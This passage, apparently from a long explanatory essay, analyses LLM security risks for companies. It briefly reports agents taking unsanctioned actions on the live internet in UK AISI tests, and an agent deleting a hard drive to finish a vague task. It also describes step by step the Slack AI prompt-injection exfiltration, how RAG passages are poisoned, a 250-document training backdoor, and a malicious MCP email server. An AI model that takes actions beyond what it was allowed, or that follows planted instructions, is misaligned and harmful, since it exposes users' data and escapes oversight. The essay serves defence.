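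Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is easier to check. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: handling untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. The email assistant has all three. The obvious one to drop is the last, by having the assistant write drafts for the employee to send.

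Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it. An employee who approves fifty drafts a day may not read each one closely.

Removing the sending tool may not be enough either. Podjarny thought an assistant without actions could do little worse than give a misleading summary, but in EchoLeak, loading an image was enough to get the data out. The company has to close every route that could carry the model's text outside.

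Sima listed permissions last, but a company would do better to start with them, because limits on what the assistant can do still hold after an attacker has influenced its choices. The other defences try to prevent that influence.

### Whether better models solve the problem

Models have become much harder to fool since Sima gave this advice. Willison describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to steal a secret from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If every attempt were equally likely to work, the chance of success would be below about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence, but a skilled attacker with a new method could still succeed. Willison still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

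Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode, in which a classifier approves the agent's actions in place of the user. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The model ran a harmful file without detecting it but never followed an attacker's instructions, so the attack was arguably not a prompt injection.

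The results so far justify giving a modern assistant somewhat more freedom than Sima's advice implied, but not yet letting it read email from strangers and make payments unsupervised.

### Sima's own assistant, and the "red herring" objection

Sima now runs an assistant of the kind he warned about. In February 2026 he told his co-host Rajan about Pepper, an AI "chief of staff" that manages his email, schedules his meetings, builds its own tools and brings in other AI agents as experts. According to the episode notes on Audible, he built the system with Claude Code over one holiday weekend. Sima and Rajan discussed the security risks of shared memory and context, but the notes describe no safeguards.

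Pepper's design raises the problem that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. If Pepper copies part of an email into its instructions to an expert agent, that agent may mistake a stranger's words for Sima's. Shared memory could make this worse, because a planted instruction that gets into a saved summary may affect later work.

Sima could build Pepper and still worry about security. Two weeks earlier, he and Rajan had predicted that prompt injection would remain the top unsolved threat of 2026. An individual may also reasonably accept a risk to their own mailbox that a CISO couldn't accept for ten thousand employees.

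A May episode of the AI Security Podcast challenged that ranking. Sounil Yu, co-founder of the security company Knostic, joined Sima and Rajan to discuss OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Yu said breaks Meta's Rule of Two. According to the podcast's notes, they discussed why prompt injection is a "red herring" compared with emergent behaviour, such as an agent deleting a hard drive to finish a badly defined task.

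Agents can cause trouble without an attacker. Willison reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises in July 2026 and found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people. The institute had turned off some of the models' safety filters and given them internet access, so an office assistant is less likely to behave this way.

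"Red herring" goes too far, because an attacker can find a weakness, use it against many companies and target their most valuable data, whereas accidents are untargeted. But the objection weakens the case for prompt firewalls, because when an agent misreads its own task, there is no malicious text for a filter to find. Limiting what the agent can delete or send works against both attacks and accidents.

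### The email in OWASP's list

Three entries in OWASP's 2025 list each cover part of the email attack. The attacker's text changes what the model does (LLM01, Prompt Injection). The assistant can send mail although its task is only to summarise (LLM06, Excessive Agency). And if the mail program displays the model's answer without checking it, the answer can load an image from the attacker's server (LLM05, Improper Output Handling).

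Sima's first three defences mostly address LLM01, and the fourth addresses LLM06. He said less about output, but his comparison with web security applies to it almost literally. *LLM Safety and Guardrails* lists SQL injection and cross-site scripting among the results of LLM05. If an assistant puts words from an email into a database command, a parameterised query will protect the database, though nothing comparable protects the model. Developers can therefore fix much of LLM05 with methods they already know.

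The 2026 edition ranks excessive agency higher, which suits assistants like this one, but it also moves improper output handling to last place, which could mislead a company that works through the list from the top. That company might remove the assistant's sending tool and still lose data because the mail window loads images from addresses the model wrote, as could have happened with EchoLeak.

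## Documents, models and tools that come from others

An attacker can mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. On the AI Native Dev Podcast, Sima imagined someone writing 500,000 times in a Word document that the chief executive is stupid, and saving it where the company's search assistant would find it. If an employee then asked about the chief executive, the assistant would repeat the insult as fact. This is data poisoning, which means planting content in a document store or in training data to change a model's output or actions.

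Sima, who ranks data poisoning close behind prompt injection, thought the method dangerous and subtle, and expected attackers to find ingenious uses for it.

### Whether repetition decides the answer

Sima compared the trick to gaming Google's rankings by setting up many websites that link to one another so that a page rises to the top. He said an LLM is influenced mainly by how often a statement appears, though the statement's source can matter too.

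With RAG this is only partly right. The application splits the document into passages and scores each one separately against the question, so identical passages get identical scores and no copy raises the score of another. Suppose the model receives the five best matches, and the company's genuine pages about the chief executive score 0.80, 0.76, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.55. If the insult scores 0.85, five copies take all five places. If it scores 0.65, copies take the last two places and the model also receives three genuine passages. If it scores 0.50, the model never receives it, however many copies there are. Copies beyond the fifth have no effect, and an application that removes duplicates would leave the attacker with one place at most.

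The attacker therefore needs a passage that closely matches the question more than one that repeats itself. Google also counted links from other sites, and basic RAG has no equivalent, so Sima was right that an LLM search is easier to manipulate. His account of repetition fits training better, since models memorise text more reliably when it appears many times in their training data.

### What one planted passage can do

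*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) shows what an attacker should write instead. The search has to find the planted passage, and the passage has to make the model give the false answer. In the simplest design, the passage opens with the expected question so that the search finds it, then tells a short false story to support the answer. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the story was that Tim Cook had left Apple to take the job.

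They planted five such passages for each of 100 questions in a store of about 2.7 million texts. The model, Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. When they planted the question alone, the search always found it, but the attack worked only 3% of the time. The false story alone worked 69% of the time, less than the full passage, because the search found it less often.

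This test favoured the attacker because the attacker's five passages could fill all five places. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted only one passage per question. Each passage attributed the correct answer to many outdated sources and said that the latest data confirmed a different one.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested a version of this attack on 921 questions, using GPT-5-mini and several ways of building the application. Ordinary RAG gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, even though at most one of the ten passages it retrieved was planted. The figure fell to 24.4% when the model could write code to search and compare a much larger set of texts on the topic. Both systems had answered about 92% of questions correctly before the attack, so the more robust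 design was no less accurate. A third design, in which one agent argued for each document, gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, though Korn's version differed from the original.

In all these tests the attacker knew the question in advance. *Confundo* (2026) adds that earlier studies often used documents too short for splitting to matter. In a real application, splitting a longer document may separate the false claim from the words that match the question.

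Attackers need less precision on the open web. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that search the web and write reports. Because these agents keep returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages, adding as few as 13 words to one page could affect reports on many different questions. The agents retrieved the planted text in 57–76% of runs on a topic and cited it in 38–51% of reports. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes inventing a world championship title in the card game 6 nimmt! and getting several leading models to repeat it.

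Technical defences may create new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers with and without several defences and found that some defences produced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. A company will miss these errors if it tests only how many attacks a defence stops.

Controlling who can add documents is probably more useful. Sima's permissions rule covers who can read a file, so it doesn't protect against a planted file that everyone may read. A company could let its assistant answer questions about pay policy only from pages that HR maintains. The assistant should also show the source of each answer, so an employee can see that a claim about the chief executive comes from a stray Word document.

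The *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), from the security firm Intrinsec, ranks poisoned document stores fourth, behind injection through retrieved documents, excessive permissions and misuse of tools. This order seems better than Sima's for most companies, because a false answer from a poisoned store usually does harm only if someone believes it, whereas the other three threats can expose data directly.

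### The Slack AI flaw

Sima's real-world example of data poisoning was Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's Slack messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described the flaw in August 2024. Suppose a developer keeps an API key in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions there for Slack AI to answer questions about the key with an error message and a link labelled "click here to reauthenticate", and to put the key in the link's address.

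When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search fetches both messages, because any workspace member can search public channels. The model follows the attacker's instruction, and if the developer clicks the link, the key goes to the attacker's website. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the answer cited only the developer's own channel, so even a careful reader would have had little reason to suspect the other message.

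Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and said that searching public channels was intended behaviour. It announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

In Sima's retelling, the attacker sent themselves a direct message, Slack AI repeated it to someone else, and the attacker used the link to steal a session token, which keeps a user logged in. Sima's own rule about permissions would have stopped that attack, because Slack AI would have been showing one person's direct messages to another. The rule would not have stopped the attack PromptArmor described, in which Slack AI used only messages that the developer was allowed to read.

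The flaw is also closer to prompt injection than to the Word document case, because the attacker's message contained instructions for the model. Podjarny pointed out that poisoning also results from mixing commands and data. But a filter that looks for instructions might catch the Slack message, while it would almost certainly miss a false statement in ordinary prose.

### Poisoning the training data

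A company can delete a planted document from its store, and the assistant will stop using it once the search index updates. The effects of planted training text are harder to undo because the text has already changed the model's parameters. It is also harder for an attacker to plant, since it has to be in place before training starts, perhaps months before it has any effect.

Attackers can take over sources that developers already trust. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demystifying LLMs and Their Security Implications*, apparently the introductory talk Sima was preparing in 2023, has a chapter called "You Can Hijack Trusted Content". *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) explains two methods. The first exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses, whose pages users download later. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change its content. The second exploits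 Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, so that the snapshot keeps the false text even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

Sima expected planted text to matter less in the huge training data of a public model than in a company's small collection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that size offers less protection than this suggests. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to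 a trigger phrase, by planting training documents that contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

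The result applies less clearly to Sima's insult, because a false claim about a well-known person has to outweigh many true ones, whereas nothing in the clean data counteracts a rare trigger phrase. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened one of the backdoors tested. Still, a company can't assume that a large model is safe just because an attacker controls only a tiny fraction of its training data, and ordinary tests won't reveal a backdoor unless they include the trigger.

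### Open models

A company that downloads a model and runs it itself has to trust whoever made the file. Sima has said little in public about tampered model files. When Cloud Security Today interviewed him in 2023, he was mostly enthusiastic about open models, because he didn't want AI to belong only to OpenAI or Google. He also thought they were useful to security researchers, because a commercial model's safety filters may keep it from discussing what people are saying on the forum 4chan.

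Models from others pose two main dangers. Some model file formats can run code when the file is loaded, so an attacker can hide ordinary malware inside. The model itself may contain a backdoor like those Souly and colleagues created. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* notes that OWASP warns of both, and Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* argues that security has not kept up with the growing number of open models.

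A company can avoid the first danger by using a format that stores only numbers and by scanning the file, but it has no equally reliable check for the second. A digital signature proves who published the file, but not that the publisher's training data was clean. For most companies, the sensible course is to use models from well-known developers and limit what those models can do.

### Tools connected through MCP

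Sima has said more about the tools that models use. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard from Anthropic for linking models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for sending email. It supplies the tool descriptions that the application gives the model and carries out the model's requests.

In April 2025 Sima and Rajan discussed the protocol in *MCP vs A2A Explained*, an episode of AI CyberSecurity Podcast. According to the episode notes, they covered remote execution, authentication and the need to limit privileges. The protocol creates these risks because a server installed on an employee's laptop runs there as a program, often with all the employee's rights. The server may also hold passwords for the services it connects to, and if it doesn't check who is calling, anyone who can reach it can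 use those passwords. The hosts expected companies to start selling "MCP firewalls". Sima has invested in Helmet Security, which would benefit from that market.

A malicious server can do harm even when the model works correctly. In September 2025 the company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its publisher had no connection with Postmark. The early versions worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the publisher's address.

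If an employee asked an assistant to send an invoice, the model would write a correct request, and both the customer and the attacker would get the invoice. A prompt firewall would not detect the attack, because the malicious line was in the server's code, not in a prompt. Authentication would not help either, since the company had given the server permission to send mail. Installing the tool from Postmark itself would have prevented the theft, as would staying on an earlier version until someone had read the changes, though few companies do that for every small package.

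### Code written by AI

AI-written code also brings in other people's work, because the model was trained on code they wrote. Sima told the AI Native Dev Podcast that AI produces insecure code by default because people mostly do. He attributed over 90% of the problems to a few familiar flaws, such as SQL injection and missing authentication. But the training data also includes secure versions, so he expected that asking for safe, reliable code would get better results. He acknowledged that he hadn't tested this systematically.

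His best evidence came from Robinhood, where a small team spent a week giving an LLM flaws found by Snyk's scanner and asking it to fix them. Sima said the fixes were highly reliable but gave no figures. Fixing such flaws is easier than writing secure software from scratch, because the scanner has already located them.

Podjarny raised the problem that more code can mean more flaws. If a company with 50 SQL injection flaws doubles its code, it may have 100, and an AI that removes a tenth of them still leaves 90. Sima accepted this. He wanted companies to give developers secure building blocks, check code as they write it and audit the finished project, but said he knew of nobody who had fully managed it.

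AI may also choose bad components. In an April 2026 episode of the AI Security Podcast, Rajan and Igor Andriushchenko, head of security at the app-building company Lovable, discussed models that recommend software packages that are abandoned or don't exist. An attacker can publish malware under a name the model invented and wait for someone to install it. According to Snyder's notes, Sima has a related worry that HR and finance staff will build their own applications with AI, outside the usual release process. Nobody would then be responsible for the checks he recommends.

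Those checks are becoming more urgent. The notes to another April episode, on Anthropic's Mythos model, describe an AI that finds previously unknown software flaws and writes working attacks. Companies can use such models to check their own code, but attackers can use them too.

### Questions for companies selling AI security

Security products also come from outside a company, and they often have access to its most sensitive systems. In March 2026 Sima and Rajan recorded an episode of the AI Security Podcast on what CISOs should ask security vendors. The episode notes list API access first, which means a customer's own software can read the product's data and control the product. This would let a security team build agents that work across several products. The hosts also called it a myth that MCP is the gold standard for such connections, so a vendor's MCP server doesn't necessarily provide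 the access a customer needs.

According to the notes, which give no source for the figure, 70% of vendors of "AI agent security" can't define an agent. A CISO can easily test a vendor by asking which actions the product chooses for itself and what happens when it chooses badly. In a live panel that the podcast released in April, Sima, Rajan and two founders discussed start-ups that secretly use human analysts to do the work of their supposed AI. They advised buyers to look for consistent results and for paying customers rather than friendly test partners.

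In the March episode, Sima also suggested consolidating on two or three large platforms and building AI tools in-house on top of them. This advice is more credible coming from him because it could hurt the start-ups he invests in. Consolidating would leave fewer suppliers to check, though a break-in at one would expose more. A small company may lack the engineers to build its own tools, and would probably do better to buy a few products and use them properly.

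### How OWASP and Steve Wilson cover these risks

OWASP's 2025 list divides the subject by where the tampering happens. LLM03, Supply Chain, recommends vetting suppliers, keeping an inventory of components and verifying model files. LLM04, Data and Model Poisoning, includes both ways of hijacking web sources. It advises developers to track where data came from, vet the companies that supply it and compare the model's output with trusted sources. The most useful entry for Sima's Word document is LLM08, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which recommends accepting only verified sources into the document store and auditing it regularly.

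This guidance is more thorough than that of Sima, who explained poisoning well but offered little defence against it. Much of the guidance is for people who train models, though. A company that buys access to a commercial model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can only question the provider and test the results.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications extends the supply chain to tools that an agent may find and connect to while it works. Its fourth entry, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), is the best match for postmark-mcp. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, by mr-akuma, groups ASI04 with LLM03 and LLM04. OWASP's sixth entry covers poisoned memory, where false information saved during one task affects later ones.

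Steve Wilson, who co-founded the OWASP project behind these lists, offers CISOs a simpler place to start in an August interview, SecureW2's *Be Water* (2026). He would treat an agent like any other new software, by finding out where it came from, scanning it for flaws and monitoring what it does. He says security teams worry about AI that can defeat any defence while their networks contain agents that nobody has catalogued or tested. He also wants coding agents to have their own credentials, so that a company can tell an agent's actions from the developer's and give the agent fewer rights.

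Wilson has built a free scanner that he says can assess an agent in about 15 minutes. A scan before installation is worth doing, but it would have passed the early versions of postmark-mcp, which were harmless. A company would have had to check each update or notice an unfamiliar address in its outgoing mail to catch the later, harmful version.
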